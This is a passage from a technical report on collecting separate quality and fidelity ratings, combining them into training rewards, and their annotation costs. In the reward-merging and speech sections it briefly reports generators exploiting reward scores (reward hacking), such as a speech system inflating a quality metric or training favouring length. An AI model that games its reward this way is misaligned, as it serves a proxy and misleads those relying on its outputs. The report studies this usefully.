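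In Hosking and colleagues' study, the raters who looked for errors also gave an overall score afterwards. For almost every kind of error, their overall scores correlated more strongly with the marked errors than the other group's scores did. The researchers call this priming, since looking for particular errors made raters give them more weight. But a higher correlation within one rater isn't always a sign of bias. Looking for errors may also have improved the scores, because someone who has just looked up a claim and found it false has a good reason to lower the overall score.

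Using different raters for each scale doesn't fully solve the problem either. As with the speaker-similarity ratings of cleaned-up speech, someone who rates only correctness still reads the polished prose and may trust it too much. Only a test that holds the facts constant can detect this. A limited search found no study that assigned the HelpSteer scales to different groups of raters.

The search for this report found no study that changed the order of the scales for chatbot answers. HelpSteer2's guidelines list helpfulness first, so annotators who followed the list formed an overall opinion before considering the facts. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators always compared answers after rating them on the scales. A simple experiment would put correctness first for half of the annotators and helpfulness first for the other half. If the average correctness score for the same answers depended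 on the order, the earlier question must have affected it. Finding no difference would be less informative, because an annotator can form an overall opinion while reading, before answering any question.

### Do model judges confuse style with correctness?

*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analysed GPT-4o's ratings of chatbot answers to a set of difficult user requests. Factor analysis of the scales gave these loadings:

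| | Quality | Accuracy | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Completeness | 0.84 | 0.36 | −0.31 |
| Style | 0.81 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Conciseness | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.60 |

Correctness and style both depend mainly on the same general factor. Multiplying their loadings and adding the results gives an implied correlation of about 0.81 between the two scores. The separate accuracy factor suggests that GPT-4o distinguished correctness from style to some extent. The correlation has the same possible explanations as the one in HelpSteer2, because stronger chatbots usually write better and get more facts right.

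*LLM Judges as Raters* goes further for student essays. It uses a statistical model to estimate how good each essay is and how strict each judge is, then measures how strongly the remaining differences between a judge's scores correlate. For 12 language models, this estimate of the halo effect ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. On two sets of English essays, it could also compare models with trained people:

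| | Median of the models | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Essay set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Essay set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The models did no worse than the people here, but the numbers depend heavily on the analysis. The same human raters had values between 0.00 and 0.26 when the statistical model included only human scores. An earlier comparison, which used different essays for people and models, gave the opposite result. The paper therefore leaves open whether people or models show more halo.

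Asking for each score in a separate request, so that the model couldn't see its other scores, worked better. This reduced the median halo estimate for six cheaper models from 0.31 to 0.16, and the estimate fell for five of the six. The test was exploratory, and its essay criteria covered writing skills, not factual accuracy. Even with separate requests, a model judging an answer's facts still sees its style.

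Some researchers already have judges score criteria separately. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges consider one criterion at a time in its main tests to avoid halo effects. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses a separate prompt for fluency, with instructions to ignore factual accuracy and a reminder that a false sentence can still read smoothly. This may keep factual accuracy from influencing the fluency score. A correctness score would need an instruction to ignore fluency, and an instruction alone may not be enough.

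A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that changed only the style of chatbot answers and measured the effect on the correctness scores a model gave them. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a related study, reports that different models agreed fairly well on obvious features, such as whether an answer refused a request, but poorly on cultural sensitivity. The language and style of the answer also affected how consistent the models were. Hosking and colleagues' human raters showed a similar pattern, with agreement of 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors on a scale where 1 is perfect.

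Giving a model judge something to compare the answer with also seems to help. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that model ratings correlated less with human ratings when the researchers removed either the scoring criteria or a reference answer, and least when they removed both. Removing the criteria lowered the correlation more than removing the reference answer. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the rating scales, so that a low number meant a good answer, and found that the reversal affected judges less on criteria they could check against an external reference. For the question about the Berlin Wall, a reference answer could be as short as "1989". Many chatbot prompts, such as a request for advice on changing careers, have no answer that could be written in advance.

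## How do separate ratings become a training signal?

Raters may score a generator's outputs separately for cleanliness and fidelity, but most training methods accept only one number per output or one winner per pair, so developers usually merge the two scores. The merging rule then determines which outputs the generator learns to produce.

Two training methods recur below. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of outputs and makes each winner more likely relative to the loser. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the generator produces several outputs for one prompt, and each output gets a reward R and an advantage:

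advantage = (R − average R in the group) / standard deviation of R in the group

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In a group of two, the advantages are always +1 and −1 unless the rewards are equal, so a tiny difference in reward has the same effect as a large one. Larger groups preserve more information about the size of the differences, but the rule for merging the ratings still determines which outputs get higher rewards.

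### Four rules, two outputs

Of the two outputs in the earlier example of preference labels, A scores 5 for cleanliness and 2 for fidelity, and B scores 3 and 5.

| Rule | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum: 0.7 for cleanliness, 0.3 for fidelity | 4.1 | 3.6 | A wins |
| Lower of the two scores | 2 | 3 | B wins |
| Fidelity of at least 4, then the highest cleanliness | Excluded | 3 | B wins |
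| Keep the pair only if one output wins on both | – | – | No label |

A weighted sum lets a gain in one score offset a loss in the other. With these weights, one extra point of cleanliness offsets a loss of 2⅓ points of fidelity, wherever on the scale the loss occurs. Under the lower-score rule, raising the higher of the two scores does not increase the reward.

With a fidelity threshold, a high cleanliness rating can't make up for failing on fidelity. But fidelity above the threshold adds nothing to the reward, so an output rated 5 for cleanliness and 4 for fidelity gets a higher reward than one rated 4 for cleanliness and 5 for fidelity, if both pass. If every output in a GRPO group fails and gets the same reward, the generator learns nothing from that group.

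Keeping only pairs in which the same output wins on both scores avoids choosing weights, but those pairs contain no information about trade-offs. If a third output scores 2 and 1, the generator can learn that A and B are both better than the third, but not whether A is better than B.

There are also rules between the weighted sum and the lower score. *Projection Optimization* (2025) studies a family called the weighted p-norm, which for two scores is

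R = (w₁ · r₁^p + w₂ · r₂^p)^(1/p)

At p = 1, this is the weighted sum. As p falls, low scores count for more, and as p approaches minus infinity, only the lowest score matters. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A still scores higher at p = −1 (3.45 to 3.41), but B scores higher at p = −2 (3.34 to 3.12). Choosing p, like choosing the weights, is therefore a decision about how much fidelity counts.

The lower-score rule also requires a given score to mean the same thing on both scales. If the raters had been 1.5 points stricter about cleanliness for both outputs, A would have scored 3.5 for cleanliness and 2 for fidelity, and B would have scored 1.5 and 5. The lower-score rule would then favour A, by 2 to 1.5, while the weighted sum would still favour A by half a point. Panels differ in strictness, so this could happen with real ratings.

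Developers can fit the weights to people's choices instead of picking them by hand. *REMOR* (2025), which trains a language model to write peer reviews, compares uniform weights with weights from a Bradley–Terry model that predicts which review people preferred from the reviews' scores on each aspect. It also smooths the weights so that no aspect drops out. Fitted weights depend on the conditions under which people chose. If people couldn't check fidelity, as with the listeners who heard "five" instead of "nine", fidelity might get almost no weight, however accurate its separate scores are.

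### How one very low score can disappear

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) argues that a weighted sum can hide a critically low score behind several slightly good ones, and that it rewards further gains on qualities that are already good enough. The paper therefore transforms each reward around a threshold, so that scores below the threshold are penalized heavily and gains above it add little.

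Training can make this worse because generators improve fastest on whatever is easiest. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a fixed weighted sum can steer training towards the easier qualities even when every separate reward is valid. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes the same danger in answers to search queries, where training can favour easy signals such as length over factual consistency. The paper's reward averages the ordinary qualities but shrinks sharply when any essential quality is near zero.

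The most direct comparison of merging rules comes from Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FACES*. Their system writes replies to people in distress, using the conversation and images of the person. It scores five things from 0 to 1: how well it understood the image, the emotion and the situation, whether it chose a suitable way to help, and how good the final reply is. The reward is

R = (average of the three understanding scores) × strategy × reply

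Suppose one reply scores 0.9 for each kind of understanding, 0.2 for strategy and 0.8 for the reply itself. The plain average is 0.74 and the product is 0.144. For a reply that scores 0.6 on everything, the average is 0.6 and the product is 0.216. The product, unlike the average, therefore favours the reply with no serious weakness over the one with the poor strategy.

Ren and colleagues applied four rules to the same candidate replies for 369 prompts. The weighted sum chose a reply with a critical failure for about nine prompts (2.4%). The geometric mean, a rule based on the lowest score, and their own product rule never did. Since the candidates and scores were identical, the difference comes from the rule, not the labelling budget. The test only covered choosing among finished replies, and a generator trained with each rule might behave differently. It also doesn't show which of the three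 safer rules is best.

In a separate test, people preferred the trained system's replies to an earlier system's 75.3% of the time. This result doesn't isolate the effect of the merging rule, because the systems also differed in their rewards and in how they assigned credit to parts of a reply. A limited search found no study that trained the same generator with several of these rules and had people check fidelity to the original.

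### One reward model for each kind of error

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, kept human ratings separate for longer than most. Their task was to answer questions from supplied passages in several sentences. They first trained a small language model on 1,000 human-written answers, then had it answer about 2,800 more questions. Annotators with the passages marked three kinds of error:

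- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, in parts of sentences
- facts that were wrong or that the passages didn't support, in whole sentences
- missing information, in the answer as a whole

Each error type had its own reward model. During training, each part of a sentence received 0.3 if the relevance model found no error and −0.3 if it did. Each sentence also received 0.5 or −0.5 for factual accuracy, and a completeness score, weighted by 0.3, was added at the end. A one-part sentence that is relevant but false therefore gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, while one that is true but irrelevant gets 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. This means that padding an answer with true but irrelevant statements can raise the total reward, although a true sentence with two irrelevant parts gets 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1.

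The comparison model learned from overall preferences. The same workers compared four answers to each question, which took about as long as marking the errors in one answer, so the two models had roughly equal annotation budgets.

For the test, workers marked errors in the answers to 200 new questions, again with the passages available. The model trained on separate errors made fewer factual errors than the preference-trained model. Its answer was more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied. Preference training had also reduced factual errors but increased irrelevance and repetition.

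People judged fidelity in this test, so the results don't depend on the reward models. But the workers applied the same error definitions as in the training data, which may have favoured the model trained on those definitions. That model had only a small lead on overall quality: workers preferred its answer in 30.5% of cases and the other model's in 24.5%. With 200 questions, this difference could easily be due to chance.

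Part of the advantage may be that narrow judgements are easier to learn. The reward model for completeness picked the right answer in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 57.2% for the overall preference model.

Wu and colleagues also changed the weight on relevance while leaving the weights on facts and completeness alone. The percentages come from their reward models:

| Weight on relevance | Parts of sentences free of relevance errors | Sentences free of factual errors | Length relative to the shortest |
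|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 64% | 76% | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 51% | 82% | 1.32 |
| 0.2 | 43% | 86% | 1.46 |

Lowering the relevance weight improved factual accuracy by ten percentage points, although the weight on facts stayed at 0.5. The model was apparently drawing more on the passages, which made its answers longer and safer but less direct. Because changing the weight on one quality can considerably affect another, a developer can't predict the final balance of qualities from the weights alone.

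Removing the factual reward and training only on relevance and completeness made the answers less faithful than they were before reinforcement learning. The share of sentences that the factual reward model judged free of errors fell from 73.5% to 64.0%. The model tended to answer without using the passages.

The experiment doesn't show whether the improvement came from keeping the errors separate. The fine-grained labels also told the model where each error was, and no comparison model was trained on the same labels merged into one score per answer.

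### Rewards from the severity of translation errors

*Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) looked more closely at the value of locating errors. It used xCOMET to mark errors in a system's translations as minor, major or critical, then rewarded each word according to the severity of the error it belonged to. The study collected no new human labels, so all the methods had the same annotation budget.

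They tried several ways of turning severities into points. The last column gives the results for English to French on COMET-22, a measure that didn't serve as the reward:

| | Correct word | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | – | – | – | – | 86.0 |
| Penalties modelled on MQM | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 86.0 |
| Right or wrong only | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.9 |
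| Halving with each step | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.2 |
| Doubling penalties | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.9 |

Penalties modelled on MQM brought no improvement, although similar ones work well for ranking systems. Ramos and colleagues attribute the success of their halving scheme to its gradual steps, but the doubling penalties are just as gradual and didn't help. The halving scheme also differs in where it takes away the most points. A minor error loses four points and a major error only two more, so the scheme puts relatively little emphasis on severe errors, which are mostly the ones that change the meaning. This result comes from a single language pair, but it suggests that the best weights for measuring fidelity may not be the best for training.

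For English to German translation, rewarding each word raised a reference-free automatic score to 75.2, compared with 72.4 for rewards that averaged xCOMET's error marks over the whole sentence. Human graders saw less of a difference. Two professional translators graded 200 segments from 0 to 100, giving averages of 66.9 and 56.1 to the word-level system and 66.8 and 57.6 to one trained on xCOMET's overall sentence score. With a stronger translation model and longer texts, the word-level version led by 2.3 points.

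None of these tests isolates fidelity, because the human graders gave one overall score and the training signal combined accuracy and fluency errors by severity. A word-level reward also depends on how precisely the model marks errors, and in Thellmann and colleagues' test, xCOMET-XXL, a larger version, matched only about a third of the errors that professionals marked.

### Fine-tuning on human error marks

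Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, used marks by professional translators instead. Their data came from the MQM ratings of WMT's 2020 and 2021 contests, with about 28,000 translations from English to German and 31,000 from Chinese to English. Their method, Training with Annotations (TWA), needs no reward model. It handles a translation in three parts:

1. The model learns to imitate the words before the first error.
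2. It learns to make each marked error less likely. If *p* is its probability of producing the marked words, the penalty is −|w| · ln(1 − *p*), where |w| is the error's MQM penalty, capped at the 5 points of an ordinary major error.
3. It ignores correct words after the first error, because they continue a text that the model shouldn't have begun.

Suppose a translation of the leaflet says "take the tablets at five with water", and a professional has marked "five" as a major error. The model learns to imitate "take the tablets at" and ignores "with water". If it gives "five" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 5 × 0.69 ≈ 3.5. Reducing the probability to 0.1 lowers the penalty to about 0.5.

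All the trained versions below draw on the same human work, so the annotation budget is fixed. A lower MetricX score is better, and a higher COMET score is better:

| | MetricX, German | COMET, German | MetricX, Chinese | COMET, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4.20 | 0.429 | 4.94 | 0.066 |
| DPO on pairs, ranked by total MQM penalty | 3.56 | 0.442 | 4.06 | 0.113 |
| Imitate every translation | 3.16 | 0.491 | 4.09 | 0.271 |
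| Imitate only error-free translations | 2.95 | 0.499 | 4.00 | 0.289 |
| Penalise any translation with an error as a whole | 3.16 | 0.485 | 3.99 | 0.284 |
| TWA | 2.88 | 0.513 | 3.97 | 0.290 |

TWA did best in German, but in Chinese, penalising the whole translation worked about as well. DPO, which received only a winner and a loser from each pair of annotated translations, usually did worse than simple imitation. This suggests that reducing detailed marks to preference pairs can lose much of what annotators recorded, at least when pairs are built this way.

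In German, ignoring the correct words after the first error improved the score more than penalising the errors did. In a step-by-step test without the human reference translations, imitating everything gave a MetricX score of 3.57. Leaving the error words out of the imitation improved it to 3.49, penalising them improved it to 3.33, and then ignoring the correct words after the first error improved it to 2.94. That last step made no difference in Chinese.

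Zhang and colleagues evaluated their models only with automatic metrics. MetricX was trained on the same MQM ratings, which might favour models trained on them, but COMET wasn't and gave a similar ranking. Neither metric scores fidelity separately. The researchers also didn't use the accuracy and fluency labels, except for minor punctuation errors. A developer who cared more about fidelity could raise |w| for accuracy errors and retrain on the existing annotations.

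When Gemini 1.5 Pro was tried as a replacement for the annotators, its marks agreed poorly with those of professionals on new translations (F1 of 0.19). This is a problem for reinforcement learning, which requires marks on every new output from the model being trained.

### Image scores that vote

Developers of image generators often merge automatic scores. *BalancedDPO* (2025) trains on a consensus among four scores: HPS and PickScore, which predict people's overall preferences; CLIP; and an aesthetic score. Models trained on one score did well on that score and poorly on the others, while the consensus version beat reduced versions of the method on all four.

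Those four scores supplied both the training signal and the test, so the results don't show whether people would find the images more faithful. The consensus also depends on which scores are included. Only CLIP specifically measures match, and scores that respond partly or entirely to appearance can outweigh it. The method needs no new human labels, and comparing its versions doesn't test different ways of using a fixed number of human ratings.

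RichHF-18K and MHP would allow a better test, because people rated match and appearance separately. A limited search found no study that trained an image generator on either dataset using several rules for merging the ratings.

### Quality and fidelity rewards for speech

The danger of rewarding cleanliness alone is clearest in speech, where a system can make a recording sound cleaner but change a word. *Aligning Generative Speech Enhancement with Perceptual Feedback* (2025) uses DPO to favour recordings with better perceived quality. In its listening test, 20 people judged 30 utterances for naturalness and listening comfort and strongly preferred the trained system, but they were not asked whether the words had stayed the same.

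In *FlowSE-GRPO*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried single rewards before combining them. When they rewarded only the DNSMOS quality score, it rose from about 3.36 to 3.59. They consider this increase implausible and a sign that the system was exploiting the score. DNSMOS fell when they rewarded only preserving the speaker's voice, or only SpeechBERTScore, which compares the content with the clean recording.

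Their combined reward divides each score by its standard deviation, then gives quality a weight of 0.6 and the other two a weight of 1 each. Without this division, a score that happened to vary more would have more influence. On noisy speech without echo, the results were:

| | Before training | Combined reward | Best with that score as the only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNSMOS overall | 3.37 | 3.55 | 3.59 |
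| Similarity to the speaker | 88.9 | 90.4 | 91.2 |
| SpeechBERTScore | 86.4 | 86.7 | 87.2 |

The combined reward improved all three scores, achieving about 80% of the gain that a dedicated reward did in quality, two thirds in speaker similarity and less than half in content. These shares are rough because the settings differed between runs. Still, content had the smallest share even though it was weighted more heavily than quality.

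Wang and colleagues chose the quality weight by trying four values, and they warn that such weights need careful tuning. They tested the system on the same scores they used as rewards, and did not run a listening test or count wrong words. The rewards came from software and clean recordings, so there was no human labelling budget to compare.

*AuraSE* also uses a weighted sum, with 40% for DNSMOS and 20% each for word accuracy, speaker similarity and SpeechBERTScore. The three fidelity measures together get 60%, but a gain of a tenth of the DNSMOS range can still offset a loss of a fifth of the word-accuracy range.

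Its training step, called Inference Policy Optimization (IPO), generates eight versions of each recording by changing the decoder's settings. The reward ranks them, and the method picks a pair for training, favouring pairs with large gaps. After some training on these pairs, the updated model generates new ones. The researchers compared this with their own versions of DPO and GRPO, starting from the same model:

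| | DNSMOS overall | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.20 | 8.8% |
| DPO | 3.25 | 9.4% |
| GRPO | About 3.3 | About 11% |
| IPO | 3.37 | 7.6% |

DPO and GRPO raised the speech's automated cleanliness scores but also increased word errors. Giving fidelity most of the weight evidently doesn't guarantee that every part of it will improve. IPO improved both measures, which suggests that the choice of candidates matters as well as the formula for scoring them. If no candidate is both cleaner and more accurate, any rule has to sacrifice either cleanliness or accuracy.

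Word errors were part of both the reward and the test, so this evidence isn't independent. The listening test described earlier was independent, but its composite scores don't isolate fidelity, and the intervals before and after IPO overlapped. As with FlowSE-GRPO, software supplied the training rewards.

### A quality limit instead of a sum

*Transcript-Supervised Post-Training of Generative Speech Enhancement on Real Recordings* uses a training method, RAM, that rewards only word accuracy, not cleanliness. A speech recogniser measures word accuracy against a written transcript. The researchers trained at several reward strengths, then chose the setting with the best word accuracy that didn't lower SCOREQ, a predictor of listeners' quality ratings, on the validation recordings. This reverses the threshold rule by setting a minimum for cleanliness and ranking by fidelity.

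| | Word accuracy, recogniser used in training | Word accuracy, Whisper | SCOREQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated recording | 87.5% | 93.0% | 1.83 |
| Before the extra training | 77.0% | 76.5% | 2.84 |
| RAM | 82.1% | 82.5% | 2.85 |
| GRPO with the same reward | 80.2% | 81.6% | 2.37 |
| Direct training through the recogniser | 83.8% | 85.2% | 2.48 |

All the trained versions used transcripts of the same recordings, so the labelling budget was fixed. The improvement was nearly the same when measured with Whisper, which played no part in the reward, and with a third recogniser. This is a more independent check of fidelity than the speech-reward studies above provide, though no listeners were asked to write down the words. The recognisers still did best on the untreated recording.

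At the chosen setting, listeners had no significant preference. With a reward 200 times stronger, they preferred the original system by 0.54 points on the scale from −3 to 3. The quality limit therefore seems to have prevented audible damage. The comparison with GRPO is less clear, because the researchers chose its settings by validation loss and did not apply the same limit.

### Keeping only consistent winners

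*AlignDPO* (2026) applies a version of the rule that discards conflicting pairs. Its task is text-to-speech, so the text is the reference for the words. The method pairs a recording without hallucinated words, the winner, with one that has them, the loser. It keeps the pair only if the winner also sounds more like the intended speaker and two independent recognisers agree about both recordings. The test uses a different recogniser to detect hallucinations, which makes the evaluation more independent of the training signal.

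Both criteria concern fidelity, so a pair can be kept even if the loser sounds cleaner. Adding a cleanliness score to the test would prevent this but discard more pairs. The selection is automatic and needs no human labelling.

A recording that wins on every quality may still be a poor training example if the model couldn't have produced it. The clean original, for example, would normally beat an enhanced recording on both cleanliness and fidelity. But in AuraSE, pairing the originals with the model's outputs lowered DNSMOS from 3.20 to 3.11 and raised the word error rate from 8.8% to 13.4%. *Aligning Generative Speech Enhancement with Perceptual Feedback* also reports that DPO was ineffective with the original as the winner. In both cases, pairs made entirely of the model's own outputs worked better.

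## What do separate scales and error marking cost?

Separate ratings give developers more choice about how to build a reward, but they take raters longer. The extra time depends mainly on what the rater has to read or hear. Asking a second question about a text the rater has just read adds little time, but requiring them to read a source document first can add a lot.

Some of the best cost figures come from three studies that collected ratings for other purposes. Kamalloo, Jafari and colleagues (2023), in *HAGRID*, hired annotators to check a language model's answers against the passages it cited. For *GenEval* (2023), a test of image generators, crowd workers answered detailed questions about whether images matched their prompts. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had software mark translation errors before ESA raters started.

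| Protocol | Unit | Time or money | Raters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P.835, three scales | One clip | About twice the cost of a single-scale test | Screened crowd | Naderi and Cutler |
| MQM | One paragraph | 38 seconds (median), or 49 seconds (average of raters' medians) | Experienced MQM professionals on double pay | Kocmi and colleagues |
| ESA | One paragraph | 29 seconds, or 34 seconds | Translators or bilingual speakers | Kocmi and colleagues |
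| ESA, correcting software's marks | One segment | 52 seconds, against 58 from scratch | Professional translators | Zouhar and colleagues |
| MQM, correcting software's marks | One segment | 12% less time than from scratch (Chinese to English), 2% less (English to German) | Professional translators | Riley and colleagues |
| Marking errors by type, passages visible | One answer | 6 minutes, $1.65 | Crowd workers who passed a test | Wu and colleagues |
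| Pairwise preferences, passages visible | Four answers, or six pairs | 6 minutes, $1.65 | The same workers | Wu and colleagues |
| Checking support in cited passages | One answer | 3 to 5 times as long as rating usefulness | Four trained annotators at $15.20 an hour | Kamalloo and colleagues |
| Questions about an image's match to its prompt | One image, one rater | 1 to 2 minutes, $0.60 with fees | Crowd workers | *GenEval* |

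A limited search found no times or prices for RichHF-18K or the HelpSteer datasets. RichHF-18K had three annotators for each of about 18,000 images, which makes about 54,000 annotations. These would cost about $32,000 at GenEval's rate. The actual cost was probably higher, because the annotators also had to click on every flaw.

### Why three scales cost twice as much

P.835 listeners hear each clip three times, but the test costs only about twice as much per clip as a single-scale one, because listeners go through the same hearing checks, equipment checks and training however many scales they use. If each round of playing and grading a clip costs the same, the two extra rounds in P.835 together cost about as much as the whole single-scale test. One round therefore accounts for about half the cost of the single-scale test, and checks and training account for the other half.

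The ratio therefore depends on the overhead. In the online version, listeners repeat the equipment and room checks every 30 minutes and the training every hour. Naderi and Cutler suggest repeating the room check only when a listener's surroundings change substantially. If this halved the overhead, P.835 would cost 12.5% less and a single-scale test 25% less, so the ratio would rise from 2 to 2.3.

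A tester could also leave out the overall question. Listeners would then hear each clip twice, at a cost of *q* + 2*l*, a quarter less than the full test. In the 2021 noise-suppression challenge and the reference conditions, the speech and background scores together accounted for 98% of the variance in average overall quality, so the overall question added little about which system was best. But the weights for predicting overall quality from those two scores differ for recordings with other kinds of damage, so it would be safer to keep the overall question for some clips and refit the weights on those.

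### Reading can take longer than marking

ESA leaves out error categories, which makes it faster than MQM by roughly a quarter per paragraph on one measure and almost a third on the other. Kocmi and colleagues give two measures because annotators took breaks of a few minutes to several hours, which made a plain average useless. Pay affects the cost difference more than time does. With MQM annotators paid double the hourly wage of ESA annotators, an MQM paragraph costs 2.6 to 2.9 times as much as an ESA one.

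These times are approximate. Zouhar and colleagues report 58 seconds per segment for what appear to be the same ESA ratings, presumably because they used a mean, which long breaks inflate. The two protocols also had different raters, and the MQM group marked far fewer errors than the raters in the original contest, whose times aren't available. A thorough MQM rating may well take longer than 38 or 49 seconds.

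Kocmi and colleagues also estimate that annotating a segment with MQM can cost up to ten times as much as giving it a single overall score. They had no timings for overall scores, so they based this figure on the difference in pay and their impression of the difference in speed.

For MQM, the time spent on a segment correlated at 0.30 with the length of the translation but only 0.06 with the number of errors marked. Both correlations are weak, and the breaks add a lot of noise, but they suggest that raters spend more time reading and looking for errors than recording them. Raters were also slightly faster per segment in longer documents, where they had to get used to a new subject less often.

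Raters speed up with practice, mostly during the first 15% of their segments. A project that divides its work among many people therefore spends more time on slow starts, because each rater has one.

### Preferences and error marks for the same questions

Wu and colleagues come closest to directly comparing error marking with pairwise labels, because the same workers did both. Marking errors in one answer took them about six minutes, as long as comparing four answers, so marking took about four times as long per answer.

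The six pairs take about a minute each, but this understates the time needed for each independent preference because the six labels overlap. A consistent rater who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C, so the third label adds no information. Comparing four answers together also means reading the passages only once, whereas six people judging one pair each would all have to read them.

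The six minutes of marking also included the time workers spent pointing to the passage sentences that contained missing information and writing a corrected version of the answer. Without the rewriting, the gap between the two methods would be smaller. Both methods were still much faster than writing answers from scratch, which took about 15 minutes per question in the project that supplied the questions.

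Whether ranking or grading uses a rater's time more efficiently can depend on the quality being rated. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) compares how closely rankings and grades matched the full results for a given amount of annotation time. Rankings were more efficient for coherence, and grades for repetition. Most of the summaries avoided repetition, so annotators found them hard to rank.

Comparing systems in pairs also takes a lot of work when there are many of them, as Sach and colleagues point out for speech. Thirteen systems form 78 pairs, so comparing every pair on one recording takes 78 judgements, whereas grading each system separately takes 13.

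A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that timed separate scales and pairwise labels on exactly the same outputs.

### What it costs to check a source

Kamalloo and colleagues had annotators judge whether an answer was useful and whether the cited passages supported it. Checking support took three to five times as long, because annotators had to read every cited passage carefully. The project needed about 1,400 hours, or roughly $21,000 at $15.20 an hour.

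Even so, it ran out of money to check every answer. Annotators rated all 4,532 answers for usefulness but checked support for only 1,911. If annotators spent all their time on these two ratings, checking the rest would have added 77% to 93% to their hours.

Adding a reference therefore makes much more work for raters than adding a question. Once they have read an answer, they can grade its clarity, completeness and style without rereading it, although each grade takes some thought. But to check the answer against three passages, they must read all three, even to give a single grade. Wu and colleagues paid raters for this extra reading, adding $0.30 to a base rate of $1.50 when a question came with at least three passages.

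### Ratings that nobody uses

Prices per rating usually leave out the work that researchers throw away. In the URGENT 2025 listening test, each clip needed eight valid ratings, but many ratings failed the reliability checks. If a share *p* of ratings passes, a tester must collect 8/*p* on average to get eight:

| Language | Accepted at first | Ratings needed for eight valid ones |
|---|---|---|
| English | 82.3% | 9.7 |
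| German | 62.8% | 12.7 |
| Chinese | 41.1% | 19.5 |
| Japanese | 28.9% | 27.7 |

For 150 clips, that is about 1,460 ratings of each system in English and 4,150 in Japanese. The real numbers were probably a little lower, because Sach and colleagues barred workers with many rejections from the next round, and acceptance then rose slightly. Rejected work costs money only if the organisers pay for it, but collecting replacement ratings always takes time. The organisers also had native speakers translate all the instructions by hand, and replaced the training and check recordings with ones in the right language.

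For HelpSteer2, a chatbot dataset, Wang and colleagues collected up to five ratings per answer and kept the three that agreed best. They then removed about 10% of the remaining data because annotators still disagreed too much about helpfulness. At most, they collected 1.85 ratings for every one they used. They also clarified the guidelines for difficult cases during the project. Agreement on helpfulness rose from a kappa of 0.465 to 0.706 before the final removal, though some of that increase came from discarding the ratings that disagreed. Some of the discarded ratings may have come from people who noticed something the others missed.

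Recruiting annotators and checking their work also take time. Wu and colleagues reviewed about 70 submissions to a five-question test and chose 15 workers. If each question took the usual six minutes, applicants spent about 35 hours in total on the test before the project had any usable labels. For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues had inspectors check every annotation and send invalid ones back for relabelling.

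A second panel can keep the answer to one question from influencing the answer to the other, but it requires more ratings and more people. In the StuPASE tests, Rong and colleagues used 419 listeners for quality and 349 for similarity to the speaker. The second test increased the number of ratings by 83%. If the same listeners had answered both questions, the researchers would have needed nearly as many ratings but fewer people to recruit and screen.

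### What a fixed budget buys

If a budget pays for *n* overall ratings, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of a system's average is σ/√*n*. If rating an item on three scales costs twice as much as one overall rating, the same budget covers *n*/2 items, and the standard error rises to σ/√(*n*/2), 1.41 times as large.

In the 2021 noise-suppression challenge, about 2,600 ratings per team gave each score a margin of error of 0.04. Twice as many single-scale ratings would have reduced that margin to about 0.028, and the margin for the difference between two teams from about 0.057 to 0.04.

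Teams 18 and 16 differed by 0.05 points in overall quality. P.835 couldn't reliably detect that difference, but a single-scale test with the same budget might just have done so. Organisers who only have to award a prize might therefore prefer the single-scale test, although it would not have shown the two teams' opposite strengths.

Combining separate scores can recover some of the lost precision. Suppose a developer averages a cleanliness score and a fidelity score with equal weights. If both have a standard deviation of σ and they correlate at ρ, their average has a variance of σ²(1 + ρ)/2. With half as many items, the standard error of the system's combined score is

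σ√(1 + ρ) / √n

If the two scores are uncorrelated, the standard error is the same as for *n* single ratings, so the extra question doesn't reduce precision. At ρ = 0.5 the standard error is 22% larger. At 0.94, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2, it is 39% larger, and the developer also learns very little from the second score. Separate scales are therefore a poor use of the budget when they measure nearly the same thing. A team could check for this with a small pilot before spending its whole budget.

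Precision matters less when raters can't detect the error. No number of extra listeners will reveal that a clear "five" should have been "nine" if none of them hears the original. Suppose the missing reference makes the average fidelity rating wrong by *b* points, and showing it costs *k* times as much per rating. The expected squared errors are:

- reference hidden: b² + σ²/n
- reference visible: kσ²/n

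Showing the reference is worthwhile when b² is larger than (*k* − 1)σ²/*n*. Suppose *k* = 4, the middle of the range for checking cited passages, and σ = 1. If the budget covers 100 ratings without the reference, showing it is worthwhile once *b* exceeds 0.17 points, and if the budget covers 2,500, the threshold falls to 0.035. A small systematic error therefore matters more in a large project, where averaging has already removed most of the random error.

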